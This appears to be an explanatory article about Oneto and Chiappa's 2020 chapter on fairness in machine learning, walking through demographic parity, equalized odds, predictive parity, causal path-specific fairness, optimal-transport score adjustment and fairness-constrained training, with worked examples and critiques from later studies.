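# "Fairness in Machine Learning" by Luca Oneto and Silvia Chiappa

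## The chapter, its aims and the fairness criteria it starts from

Fairness in machine learning is the study of how to keep a model's outputs from depending unfairly on characteristics such as race, gender or disability. Researchers began studying it as models started to inform decisions about loans, hiring, pretrial detention, child protection and health care. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a book chapter by Luca Oneto and Silvia Chiappa, introduces the subject mostly through methods they had helped develop. It contains no new experiments.

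The chapter began as a tutorial at the International Neural Network Society's meeting on big data and deep learning, held in Sestri Levante, Italy, on 16–18 April 2019. The meeting had just over 80 researchers from 20 countries and six tutorials, according to its proceedings, *Recent Advances in Big Data and Deep Learning*. Oneto and Anguita (2020) explain in their *Introduction* to *Recent Trends in Learning From Data* that the book collects those tutorials. Oneto edited it with Navarin and two other colleagues. Springer published the book in 2020, and a free copy of the chapter went online on 31 December of that year.

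Oneto, then at the University of Pisa, came to fairness from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when a model that fits its training data will also work on new data. Oneto had written about model selection, ships' fuel consumption and student dropout before starting to work in 2018 with Donini, Pontil and others on training models under fairness constraints. Chiappa, at the AI company DeepMind, had worked on causal definitions of fairness and on ways of reshaping the distribution of a model's scores. The chapter draws on both researchers' fairness work throughout.

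### How the authors frame the field

Oneto and Chiappa trace unfairness to biases in the training data and inaccuracies in the model. They group the remedies by when they are applied. Pre-processing changes the data before training, in-processing adds a fairness constraint or penalty to the training, and post-processing adjusts the outputs of a finished model. They call this grouping imprecise and incomplete. For example, one of Chiappa's own methods constrains the training so that a later correction of the outputs will work properly. They add that the same method could generate fair datasets, which would make it pre-processing as well.

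They then name four gaps in the literature. Most fairness criteria compare a model's outputs across groups without accounting for how the data arose. Most methods equalize an average or some other summary rather than the whole distribution. Developers usually build a fair model for one task, though they often reuse all or part of it on others. Few frameworks cover many settings and criteria at once with mathematical guarantees. The chapter addresses these gaps in turn with work from their own papers: causal graphs, optimal transport (a way of moving one distribution onto another with as little total movement as possible), representations learned from several tasks, and a general theory of training under fairness constraints. A last method deals with laws that restrict the use of the sensitive attribute.

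Oneto and Chiappa acknowledge this selectiveness. They write that they are highlighting areas that deserve more attention, and they refer readers who want a catalogue of definitions to three earlier surveys. Still, the list of gaps closely matches their own publications, so readers should not take it as a neutral account of what the field lacked in 2020.

### Three statistical criteria and two legal terms

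Suppose a dataset holds, for each person, a sensitive attribute A with two values, other features X, and an outcome Y that equals 1 if, say, the person repays a loan. A model outputs a score S, its estimate of the probability that Y = 1, and predicts Ŷ = 1 whenever S exceeds a threshold. Oneto and Chiappa start from the three fairness criteria they consider most popular for such a model.

Demographic parity holds when each group receives the positive prediction at the same rate:

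P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The true outcome plays no part in this formula. (Strong demographic parity extends the idea to the whole distribution of S, so that the rates match at every threshold.) Equalized odds brings the outcome in. For both y = 0 and y = 1,

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1)

With y = 0 the formula equates the groups' false positive rates. With y = 1 it equates their true positive rates, and so their false negative rates too. Predictive parity swaps the places of prediction and outcome:

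P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

One fairness criterion requires the model to have the same precision in each group, meaning that the same share of the people it approves go on to repay. Calibration, a related condition on scores, holds when people with the same score have the same chance of repaying, regardless of group.

US discrimination law has two concepts, disparate impact and disparate treatment. The chapter defines disparate impact as an apparently neutral policy that harms a protected group more than another. It names disparate treatment without defining it. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020), a more mathematical survey from the same year, describes disparate treatment as giving different outcomes to people who are alike except in the sensitive attribute. The term also covers deliberately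 using a stand-in for that attribute, such as neighborhood in place of race.

A rough test for disparate impact is to divide the disadvantaged group's rate of positive decisions by the other group's rate and treat a result below 0.8 as a warning. Del Barrio and colleagues trace this "four-fifths rule" to a California employment commission in 1971.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose that 50 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, a classifier approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

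| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Approved and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved and would default | 10 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% |

Equalized odds holds exactly. Demographic parity fails, with a selection-rate ratio of 0.64, well below four-fifths. Predictive parity also fails, because half of the approved applicants in the second group default, compared with a fifth in the first.

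The cause is the difference in base rates, the share of each group for whom Y = 1. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The group's selection rate is then p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, as equalized odds requires, del Barrio and colleagues show by subtraction that the gap in selection rates equals

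(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

Here that is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the 18-point gap in the table. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the classifier approves good and bad applicants at the same rate, so it is useless. Better prediction does not help, since a perfect classifier would approve 50% of one group and 20% of the other.

Precision works in a similar way. Among approved applicants, the odds of repaying are the group's original odds multiplied by TPR/FPR. The classifier multiplies every group's odds by four, so odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1 (80% precision) and odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 1 (50%). If the classifier makes any false positives, groups with different original odds will therefore have different precision.

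Some pairs of criteria can both hold, but the groups' error rates then differ. Suppose the lender approves 20 people in each group, of whom 16 repay. Demographic parity and predictive parity both hold, but the lender has approved 16 of the 20 good applicants in the second group and only 16 of the 50 in the first. Del Barrio and colleagues show that, in general, the ratio of the true positive rates must be the inverse of the ratio of the base rates. They also show that predictive parity is compatible with equality of opportunity, a weaker criterion that equates only the true positive rates. This lender could approve 80% of good applicants in both groups with 80% precision in both, but the false positive rates would then be 20% in the first group and 5% in the second.

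Anyone who sets a fairness target for groups with different base rates has to decide which inequality to accept, and that decision is moral or legal rather than mathematical. Oneto and Chiappa do not discuss this conflict between criteria. They cite Chouldechova's 2017 paper on it, in a string of 70 references to fairness definitions, but not the other well-known paper on it, by Kleinberg and co-authors. The gap is surprising because their main real-world case is the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending, which critics judged by error rates and its vendor judged by predictive parity. Their own answer to that dispute is causal and does not depend on the conflict between criteria. But a newcomer who learned the three criteria from this chapter alone could reasonably try to satisfy all of them.

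### What other surveys include

Del Barrio and colleagues cover fewer topics than the chapter, but in more depth. They concentrate on demographic parity and equalized odds, prove three impossibility results, and work out how much accuracy a model must give up to meet each criterion. They share the chapter's interest in optimal transport, which suggests that this interest was more common than the chapter's emphasis on Oneto and Chiappa's own work might imply.

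Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in the later survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, start with more basic questions than the chapter does. They begin with theories of justice and use the example of admission to a music school to ask whether the aim is to correct a past wrong, such as the rejection of a good violinist, or to distribute this year's places. They also ask whether fairness concerns the committee's procedure or its final list. They associate disparate treatment with procedure and disparate impact with outcomes, which explains why the law has both better than a pair of definitions does. Oneto and Chiappa acknowledge that ethical and sociological judgment must decide which influences count as unfair, but they offer no guidance on how to make it. Tang and colleagues also review fairness over time, which the chapter leaves out. That topic has since grown enough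 for Gohar and colleagues to survey it separately in 2025, and Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) refer readers to that survey in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*.

The chapter includes a table of 24 public datasets common in fairness research, which newcomers can use directly, with their sizes, sensitive attributes and prediction tasks. They include census records for predicting income, the COMPAS records, German credit applications, law school admissions, New York police stops and about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The datasets vary in quality, which the chapter does not discuss. The German credit data have 1,000 rows and combine gender with marital status in a single attribute. One collection of student records has 300 rows. The wine-quality data treat the color of the wine as the sensitive attribute, which is fine for testing an algorithm but has no bearing on justice.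 The COMPAS records have a deeper problem, which the chapter raises elsewhere. Police attention falls unevenly on neighborhoods, so arrest records partly measure policing. Even with perfect cleaning, none of the 24 could show how a population would change under a decision rule that nobody has yet used, because they are fixed datasets.

### Decisions that change people's futures

In their conclusion, Oneto and Chiappa acknowledge one limitation: they do not discuss how decisions affect people's futures, which makes it necessary to consider fairness over time. They do not cite *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, an influential earlier analysis of this problem by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018). Liu, Dean and colleagues modeled a bank that lends to two groups with different distributions of credit scores, where a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default. They used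 the model to study how a lending rule changes the average score of the disadvantaged group.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that repaying a loan adds 50 points to a person's score and defaulting subtracts 100. A loan then raises the person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Suppose also that the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. An unconstrained bank lends only above 80%, and its loans raise scores on average. People between 67% and 80% would also benefit on average, but the bank refuses them. Below 67%, a loan lowers a person's expected score.

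Liu and colleagues assume this ordering, with the bank stricter than the borrower's own interest would require, and prove that a profit-maximizing bank then never lowers a group's average score. A bank under a fairness constraint might lower it. If demographic parity leads the bank to lend to people in the middle band, the disadvantaged group gains. But if that group is a small part of the market, most of the bank's profit comes from the larger group, so the bank stays close to the lending rate that suits the larger group and applies it to both. If lending at that rate includes enough people in the band below 67%, the smaller group's average score falls.

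Equality of opportunity can cause the same harm. It can also lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint. Neither criterion is always safer, because in some settings demographic parity hurts and equality of opportunity helps, while in others the reverse is true. The case for a constraint is stronger if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because the constraint then does harm over a smaller range.

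The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal does not affect a person's score and that the score captures everything relevant about repayment. It shows that a fairness constraint can hurt the people it is meant to protect, but not how often this happens in practice.

Later work has found the opposite in some cases. Valdrighi and colleagues compare lending policies that could not be made fairer on the original data without raising the bank's costs. They let each policy change the population, then measure fairness and costs again. Sometimes a fairer policy now does at least as well as a less fair one on both measures and better on one. If the policy aims to help the worse-off group and never lowers anyone's acceptance rate, this happens whenever accepting disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point leads to lower later costs from them than rejecting them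 would. In an experiment on FICO credit-score data, fairer policies outperformed those that gave fairness only a small weight when the bank's costs came only from the loans it made.

If the bank's loss counts classification errors, the bank can also gain because applicants have become less creditworthy, so a gain for the bank does not necessarily mean that borrowers gain.

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, reach a compatible result with a different measure of fairness, the gap between the groups' average scores. In a single round, closing the gap can cost the decision-maker almost all of its profit, even when the groups start out nearly identical. Over many rounds, simple policies that invest in raising scores can close it at low cost. Both 2026 papers rest on stylized models with one score per person, so they show what can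 happen under stated conditions. That is enough to make the chapter's omission serious, because the apparent loss from a fairness constraint, and even whether the constraint helps, can depend on the time horizon.

### Reception

Altmetric, which tracks online attention to research, gives "Fairness in Machine Learning" a score of 22 as of 9 February 2021, higher than 91% of works of similar age. Its other figures, from July 2024 or later, show 14 citations in the Dimensions database and 267 readers on Mendeley, a reference manager. Of the 185 readers whose position Altmetric could identify, 116 were students (46 doctoral, 46 master's and 24 undergraduate). A count from one database is a weak measure of influence, but many student readers and few citations are about what one would expect of a text that people learn from before moving on to other work.

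Oneto continued to use the chapter in teaching. It came first on the reading list of a tutorial that Oneto helped prepare for IJCAI 2020, a large international AI conference. The tutorial also listed unfairness over time among the field's unexplored areas.

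## Unfairness as an unfair causal path

None of the three statistical criteria takes account of why outcomes differ between groups. Oneto and Chiappa address this with causal Bayesian networks.

A causal Bayesian network is a graph with no loops, in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its direct causes, and the product of these distributions gives the probability of any combination of values. A causal path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. If a causal path runs from A to Y, A is a potential cause of Y.

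Oneto and Chiappa add a moral label, fair or unfair, to each path. They consider a dataset unfair if it contains an unfair causal path that starts at the sensitive attribute. Chiappa and Isaac (2019) had already proposed this definition in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, which the chapter follows closely.

### Police searches and the outcome test

The chapter's first example is police searches for contraband. Race (A) influences a set of characteristics (C), which influence whether a person carries contraband (Y). The graph is A → C → Y, and the joint distribution is p(A) × p(C | A) × p(Y | C). Oneto and Chiappa treat this path as fair. An even-handed officer would search anyone whose chance of carrying contraband, given C, exceeds a single threshold. Using a lower threshold for minorities adds an unfair arrow from race directly to the decision to search.

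The outcome test is meant to detect that arrow by comparing how often searches succeed. If searches of minorities find contraband less often, the police may be searching minorities on weaker grounds. But the test is less reliable than the chapter suggests, because success rates can differ even when the police apply the same threshold to everyone. Suppose officers search everyone with more than a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If the white people above that threshold mostly have a 40% chance and the minority people above it mostly have a 15% chance, searches of minorities will succeed much less often. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

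Predictive parity has the same formula as the outcome test, but it is not always an equivalent test for a model. The outcome test depends on Y being actual possession of contraband, which an officer's prejudice cannot change. A developer may only have records of whom the police searched, in which case Y means "was searched". If the officers used a double standard, the unfair arrow then runs from A into Y. A model could learn that double standard and still satisfy predictive parity, because the criterion would only compare the model's predictions with the officers' decisions.

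### Why a perfect predictor can be unfair

The chapter generalizes this into its central argument:

1. In some datasets, an unfair causal path runs from A to Y.
2. A model that predicts Y perfectly makes no errors in any group, so it satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity.
3. Its predictions are identical to Y, so they carry the same unfair influence as Y.
4. Therefore a model can satisfy both criteria and still be unfair.

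The argument is sound, but it shows only that satisfying these criteria does not prove fairness. Oneto and Chiappa draw the stronger conclusion that the criteria are inappropriate whenever an unfair path reaches Y. The search example can also show that a fair model may fail them. Suppose the police search white people above a 10% chance of carrying contraband and minorities above 5%. A fair model that applies 10% to everyone matches the records for every white person, but minorities between 5% and 10% count as false negatives. Because the model is fairer than the police were, its false negative rate is zero for white people and positive for minorities, which violates equalized odds.

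The suitable criterion therefore depends on the graph. Chiappa and Isaac match demographic parity to cases where every causal path from A to Y is unfair, and equalized odds or calibration to cases where every path is fair. Drago Plecko and Elias Bareinboim have since worked on the cases in between, where only some paths are unfair. They use the legal idea of business necessity, which lets a decision-maker use some variables that correlate with a protected trait because those variables matter to the job or the loan. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) reports an experiment that removed different sets of causal influences from the data. Removing all of them gave the smallest gap between groups in positive predictions and the largest departure from predictive parity. Removing only some gave results in between. On this account, the criteria conflict partly because they correspond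 to different choices about which paths to allow.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, go further and imagine a world in which A has no causal effect on Y. Base rates are then equal, and a model that learns from that world's data satisfies all three of demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. In simulations and on US mortgage data, methods that transform the training data to approximate such a world brought the criteria into agreement without reducing accuracy, as measured on the transformed data. This approach depends on a large moral premise. Leininger and colleagues say that equal base rates are justified if discrimination and biased data collection explain the whole difference between groups. Someone who thinks they explain only part of it still has to choose between the criteria.

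There is also disagreement about correlations that A does not cause. Chiappa and Isaac give the example of an employer who hires on education alone, where education also influences religious participation. Hiring then correlates with religion, but they see no problem because no causal path runs from religion to hiring. US law may still prohibit such a disparity. *Mind the Gap* (2024) interprets the disparate treatment doctrine as a ban on the direct effect of a protected trait, but notes that disparate impact can cover any large disparity, including one from a common cause, unless business necessity excuses it.

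### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, developed by Equivant (formerly Northpointe), is a risk assessment tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used before trial to judge whether defendants were likely to reoffend. It scores defendants from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counts as medium or high risk. Journalists at ProPublica compared the scores with whether the defendants went on to reoffend.

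| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as reoffending | 52% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 58% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high rating, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS had a disparate impact. Equivant replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity at key thresholds. The table's figures roughly support this, since they imply that about 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with a medium or high rating reoffended. Later analyses confirmed Equivant's claim and attributed the disagreement to the difference in base rates.

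Oneto and Chiappa think ProPublica and Equivant both used the wrong test. Both treated recorded reoffending as the truth, but it partly reflects policing, which is often heavier in poor and non-white neighborhoods. The graph shows this as an arrow from race to recorded reoffending (through neighborhood, which is not in the data) and another path through prior arrests, which COMPAS uses as an input. If those paths are unfair, we can't tell whether COMPAS is fair from ProPublica's error rates or Equivant's precision. Chiappa and Isaac add that, in that case, it doesn't matter that the two criteria are incompatible.

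This is a good criticism of the evidence on both sides, but it does not show which side is right. Chiappa and Isaac present their graph as a possible one, and they do not estimate how much of the 13-point gap in recorded reoffending comes from policing. If very little of it did, the original dispute would be almost unchanged.

### Separating the paths in college admissions

The chapter's main example of measuring unfairness resembles a well-known case at Berkeley in the 1970s. Its graduate schools admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared when men and women were compared within each department.

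In the chapter's graph, gender (A) can affect admission (Y) in three ways. The direct path A → Y means that the college treats men and women with the same qualifications and choice of department differently. The other two paths run through qualifications (Q) and department (D). Chiappa and Isaac call the direct path "certainly" unfair but do not settle whether the department path is. The college might fairly disclaim responsibility for where women apply, but society might not if women avoid some departments because they are discouraged from applying. If the college lowered admission rates in certain departments because women chose them, the arrow from department to admission would also be unfair.

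Suppose the direct path and the department path are both unfair. The path-specific effect is the average change in Y when women count as men along those two paths and remain women along the path through qualifications. To compute the new average, take the average outcome for men with each combination of Q and D, then weight it by how common that Q is among women and how common that D is among men:

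Σ E[Y | male, Q, D] × P(Q | female) × P(D | male)

Subtracting women's actual average gives the effect.

The same idea can apply to one person. Let Y be an admission score, code men as 1 and women as 0, and treat department as a number that is higher for departments where admission is easier. With invented coefficients, the equations might be:

D = constant + 1 × A + noise

Y = constant + 2 × A + b × Q + 3 × D + noise

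Suppose a woman scored 10. The noise terms represent everything about her that the equations leave out, and we can work out their values from her record. To correct her score, we keep those values and change her gender only along the unfair paths, which leaves her qualifications unchanged. If only the direct path is unfair, her score rises by 2, to 12. If the department path is also unfair, her department value rises by 1, which adds another 3 points and brings her score to 15.

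In this linear model, every woman gets the same correction, which equals the average effect. In a nonlinear model, the correction can differ from person to person, and the noise may have several possible values. Oneto and Chiappa then draw many plausible values and average the results.

### Correcting averages and correcting individuals

In 2018, Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser proposed keeping the average unfair effect close to zero while training the model. When their model makes a prediction, it has to average over every variable that gender influences unfairly, so two women with equal qualifications who chose different departments would get the same score. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2019) instead corrects each woman's department value, which preserves the difference between the two women. In the linear case, both methods can subtract the same unfair effect, but Chiappa's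 starts from a prediction that uses the individual's whole record.

If the equations are wrong, the leftover noise will contain information about gender, and the method will carry that information into the corrected prediction. Chiappa therefore adds a penalty during training that pushes the inferred hidden traits of men and women toward the same distribution.

Chiappa tested the method on census records, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 and treating the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unfair. An uncorrected model was 82.7% accurate. The corrected model's accuracy ranged from 81.2% with no penalty to 73.4% with the strongest penalty. Chiappa judged the model to be fair at about 78% accuracy, because the hidden traits of men and women looked similar at that point. Nabi and Shpitser's method was 73.8% accurate even when the limit on the unfair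 effect was too loose to matter, so averaging caused nearly all of its loss in accuracy. On German credit data, accuracy stayed at 76.0% after Chiappa's correction.

The comparison favors correcting individuals, but on the census data the fair model lost about half of the uncorrected model's accuracy gain over a dummy classifier. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in an earlier version of the same paper, give the dummy classifier's accuracy as 74%. Neither dataset contains the correct answers, because nobody knows what these people would have earned in the counterfactual world.

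Chiappa and Gillam also ran a test where they had a better idea of the right answer. They altered Berkeley admissions data for 4,526 applicants so that the college discriminated directly against women. On the altered data, a model using both gender and department was 71.6% accurate, and one using only department was 67.9% accurate. Their method reached 67.1%, close to the 67.9% target. This is better evidence that the correction works, though only on a simple causal graph they already knew.

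### When nobody knows the graph

Outside such tests, researchers seldom know the graph, but Chiappa's method requires someone to supply it. Oneto and Chiappa warn that a wrong graph or poor estimates make the measured effect imprecise. Sometimes the effect cannot be estimated even with the correct graph. If family income influences both department choice and admission, but ordinary records omit it, researchers cannot use those records to separate the direct effect of gender from its effect through department, however many applicants they include.

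*PC-Fairness* (2019) describes a way to compute bounds on path-specific unfairness when the data cannot determine its exact value. If the whole range lies above zero, we can still conclude that there is unfairness, but if it includes zero, we cannot tell whether there is any.

A rough graph may also be enough if the moral judgments apply to whole groups of variables. Plecko and Bareinboim use a template that separates variables that share causes with the sensitive attribute from those that transmit its effects, without specifying an arrow for every pair. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) shows that an analyst who wants to allow one variable in a group but not another has to separate their contributions, which requires a more detailed graph.

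Even if people agreed about the facts, they would still have to decide which causal paths to label unfair. Lam (2024) argues in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* that people on the political left tend to blame group disparities on external circumstances and people on the right tend to blame them on individual behavior, so they will call different paths unfair. They can use a causal graph to find where they disagree, but not to determine who is right.

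### Whether race and sex have separable effects

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the causal graphs themselves. Path-specific methods depend on modularity, the assumption that each arrow is a separate mechanism that can be changed without altering the others. Chiappa and Isaac state this assumption openly. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that it fails for social categories, because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

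Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex to religion. A graph might show "Catholic" causing belief in papal infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass. Modularity would then imply that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a temple without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or any of its other effects. That is absurd, because these practices help make Catholicism what it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the same is true of sex and choice of department. The association of mathematics with men is part of the social meaning of sex, so it makes little sense to hold that association fixed and look for the effect of "sex on its own".

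They also compare sex with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but this is not discrimination in the sense that worries us, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Discrimination by sex is a special wrong because sex shapes careers, expectations and standing. A graph that separates the direct effect of sex from these other effects therefore leaves out what makes the discrimination wrong.

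Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, mention a partial reply, which is to study a change in how a decision-maker perceives a person's race rather than a change in race itself. For example, researchers can change only the name on a job application. This gives the direct path a clear meaning, at least as a description of what the employer does. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such individual changes are possible but dispute what most researchers infer from them. The reply also helps little with indirect paths, because changing how a college perceives an applicant can't change the schooling she had or the department she chose. The corrected score of 12 in the admissions example is therefore easier to defend than the 15.

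### When fair policies leave people worse off

Nilforoshan and colleagues also raise a practical objection. They consider decision-makers who all want more graduates and who either value diversity, to different degrees, or are indifferent to it. They prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, if a policy satisfies path-specific fairness, the college could adopt another policy that all these decision-makers would prefer. In a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, every causal definition of fairness they tested led to fewer graduates and a less diverse class than an available alternative.

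The best policies for these decision-makers rank applicants within each group and admit those above a cutoff, which may differ by group. A causal constraint usually rules out all the best combinations of cutoffs.

One version of path-specific fairness can turn admission into a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance, regardless of preparation. It requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people that applicant might have been with a different race along the unfair path. For the applicant with the highest chance, the average can be that high only if all those counterparts have the same chance. If any applicant could have had any test score in the other group, the same reasoning extends this equality to the whole pool.

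The lottery result does not hold if changing race would shift everyone's test score by the same amount, because the college can then adjust one group's cutoff by that amount. The chapter's linear model behaves this way, although Nilforoshan and colleagues doubt that real test scores do. Chiappa's method also avoids the lottery. The proof needs the condition to hold in both directions, but the method gives a woman the average score of her possible male counterparts and leaves men as the baseline.

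The wider result is harder to avoid. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) gives a procedure that maximizes a desired outcome while keeping decisions causally fair. The procedure finds the best policy within that constraint, but Nilforoshan and colleagues had already compared the best policies of that kind with unconstrained ones. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) also takes a causal approach and concludes that fairness and utility are almost always in tension.

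Two points weaken the result as an argument against causal fairness in particular. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar theorem for ordinary equalized odds, so switching back to statistical criteria does not help. Their decision-makers also care only about outcomes, so the result does not refute someone who thinks it wrong for race to influence admission along a certain path, whatever the effect on graduation or diversity.

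Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend that people who do judge by results drop the constraint and include the value of diversity in the goal. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) takes a related approach, deriving the decision rules that give the best available combinations of the decision-maker's utility and a fairness score. A college using this approach would still need causal knowledge to predict who would graduate if admitted.

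## Making one model fair by equalizing distributions or averages

Oneto and Chiappa also describe two general methods that, unlike path-specific methods, don't need a causal graph. The first adjusts a trained model's scores so that every group has the same distribution. The second adds a fairness constraint to the training and, in practice, equalizes only the groups' average scores.

### What equal averages can hide

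Suppose three people in one group have scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and three in another have 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both groups average 0.5. With a threshold of 0.55, a lender approves one person from each group, so demographic parity holds. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.7, it approves nobody from the first group and still approves one person from the second.

Strong demographic parity rules this out by requiring equal approval rates at every threshold τ:

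P(S > τ | A = 0) = P(S > τ | A = 1)

The stronger version of demographic parity matters when a lender may tighten its standards later, or when people use the score itself, such as a predicted exam mark. Like ordinary demographic parity, it does not depend on the true outcome Y, so it is no help to someone who thinks different repayment rates justify different approval rates.

### Moving scores to a common distribution

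Optimal transport measures how far apart two distributions are by the least movement needed to turn one into the other. When each score is a single number, matching people by rank requires the least movement. In the example, the lowest scores differ by 0.3, as do the highest, and the middle scores are equal. The average of these differences, 0.2, is the Wasserstein-1 distance.

It is also the gap in approval rates averaged over all thresholds. At thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4, the lender approves everyone in the first group and two-thirds of the second. At thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, it approves nobody in the first group and one-third of the second. At all other thresholds the rates are equal. The gap is therefore one-third over 60% of the scale and zero elsewhere, which averages to 0.2.

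In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) prove this equality in general and add a third quantity, the expected share of decisions that change when scores are moved. Moving a person's score from 0.4 to 0.25 changes the decision only if the threshold lies between those numbers. If every threshold is equally likely, the chance of that is 0.15, the distance moved. The average distance moved therefore equals the expected share of decisions that change.

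To make the groups match, we can move their scores to a common target, the Wasserstein barycenter. This is the distribution that all the groups can reach with the least total movement, weighted by group size. The Wasserstein-2 version uses squared distances, so its target at each rank is the weighted mean of the groups' scores. With equal weights, the target scores here are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The lowest scorer in each group moves by 0.15, for a total squared movement of 0.045. Moving only one of them the whole 0.3 would double that to 0.09. Everyone keeps the same rank within their own group.

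Oneto and Chiappa recommend Wasserstein-2 for regression and Wasserstein-1 for classification, because Wasserstein-1 changes the fewest decisions. They do not mention that, with two groups of unequal size, the Wasserstein-1 barycenter is the larger group's distribution. If the first group has three times as many people as the second, moving its scores adds three times as much to the total distance, so the total is smallest when only the second group's scores move. Wasserstein-2 would at least move both groups' scores, with a target of 0.325 for the lowest rank.

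A developer can also make only part of the correction, using a parameter t that moves each score a fraction of the way to its target. With t = 0.5, the first group's scores become 0.325, 0.5 and 0.675, the second group's become 0.175, 0.5 and 0.825, and the distance between the groups falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The chapter's formula averages scores at the same rank, but its step-by-step algorithm averages ranks at the same score. The algorithm therefore gives a different and less efficient partial correction, so the formula is the better one to implement.

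The Wasserstein-2 barycenter has a second justification when the original scores are the best possible predictions and we measure error by its square. Moving a score by d then adds d² to its expected squared error, so the smallest squared movement also gives the smallest loss of accuracy. If we measure unfairness by the groups' squared distance from the barycenter, moving everyone halfway removes three-quarters of the unfairness and adds only a quarter of the error that full parity would add. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (2020) studies this kind of trade-off, and *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) concerns classifiers whose balance can be adjusted after training, as t can. Real scores are only estimates, however, and if a model underrates one group, raising that group's scores may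 make the model more accurate.

### How transport performed on four datasets

Jiang and colleagues tested two ways of using the barycenter with logistic regression, a standard model for predicting probabilities. One adjusts the trained model's scores, and the other penalizes distance from the barycenter during training. They compared these with an ordinary model and several earlier fairness methods, including one that constrains approval rates at a single threshold. The sensitive attributes were race and gender in the census data, age in the German credit and bank marketing data, and racial composition in data on crime in US communities.

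Each cell below gives the error rate and then the disparity between groups, both averaged over thresholds. The disparity is a sum over pairs of groups, so disparities can be compared within a column but not between columns.

| | Census income | German credit | Bank marketing | Community crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 19.8%, 0.806 | 31.9%, 0.103 | 13.8%, 0.610 | 19.5%, 7.649 |
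| Constraint at one threshold | 19.8%, 0.166 | 32.0%, 0.149 | 11.0%, 0.076 | 26.3%, 2.003 |
| Transport after training | 21.4%, 0.042 | 32.7%, 0.023 | 14.4%, 0.062 | 36.3%, 0.680 |
| Transport penalty in training | 20.8%, 0.044 | 31.1%, 0.003 | 15.1%, 0.050 | 31.5%, 0.039 |

Adjusting the finished scores takes little more than sorting, yet it gave good results. On the census data, it removed about 95% of the disparity and added 1.6 points of error. On the bank data, it removed about 90% and added 0.6 points.

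The results on the crime data are less encouraging. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for crime, so a model that never predicted high crime would be wrong about 30% of the time and have no disparity. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model trained with the penalty had 31.3% error and zero disparity, about what that model would produce. The same thing seems to have happened on the German credit data, where about 30% of applicants are bad risks and the penalized model had 30.6% error and zero disparity. Jiang and colleagues chose each method's settings by lowest disparity, which favors models that make the same prediction for everyone. Their results show that transport can control disparity, but a developer would also have to consider accuracy when choosing the settings.

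Jiang and colleagues prove that parity in the training data will approximately hold for new people if every group is large enough. For two groups, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 112,000 people per group as sufficient. This is probably far more than necessary, but the German credit data have 1,000 people in total.

### Fairness as a constraint on training

The chapter's second method starts from empirical risk minimization, which chooses the model with the smallest average error on the training data. *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018) adds the condition that, among people whose true outcome is positive, the average errors of the two groups differ by at most ε. If we count wrong decisions as errors and set ε to zero, this condition is equality of opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates.

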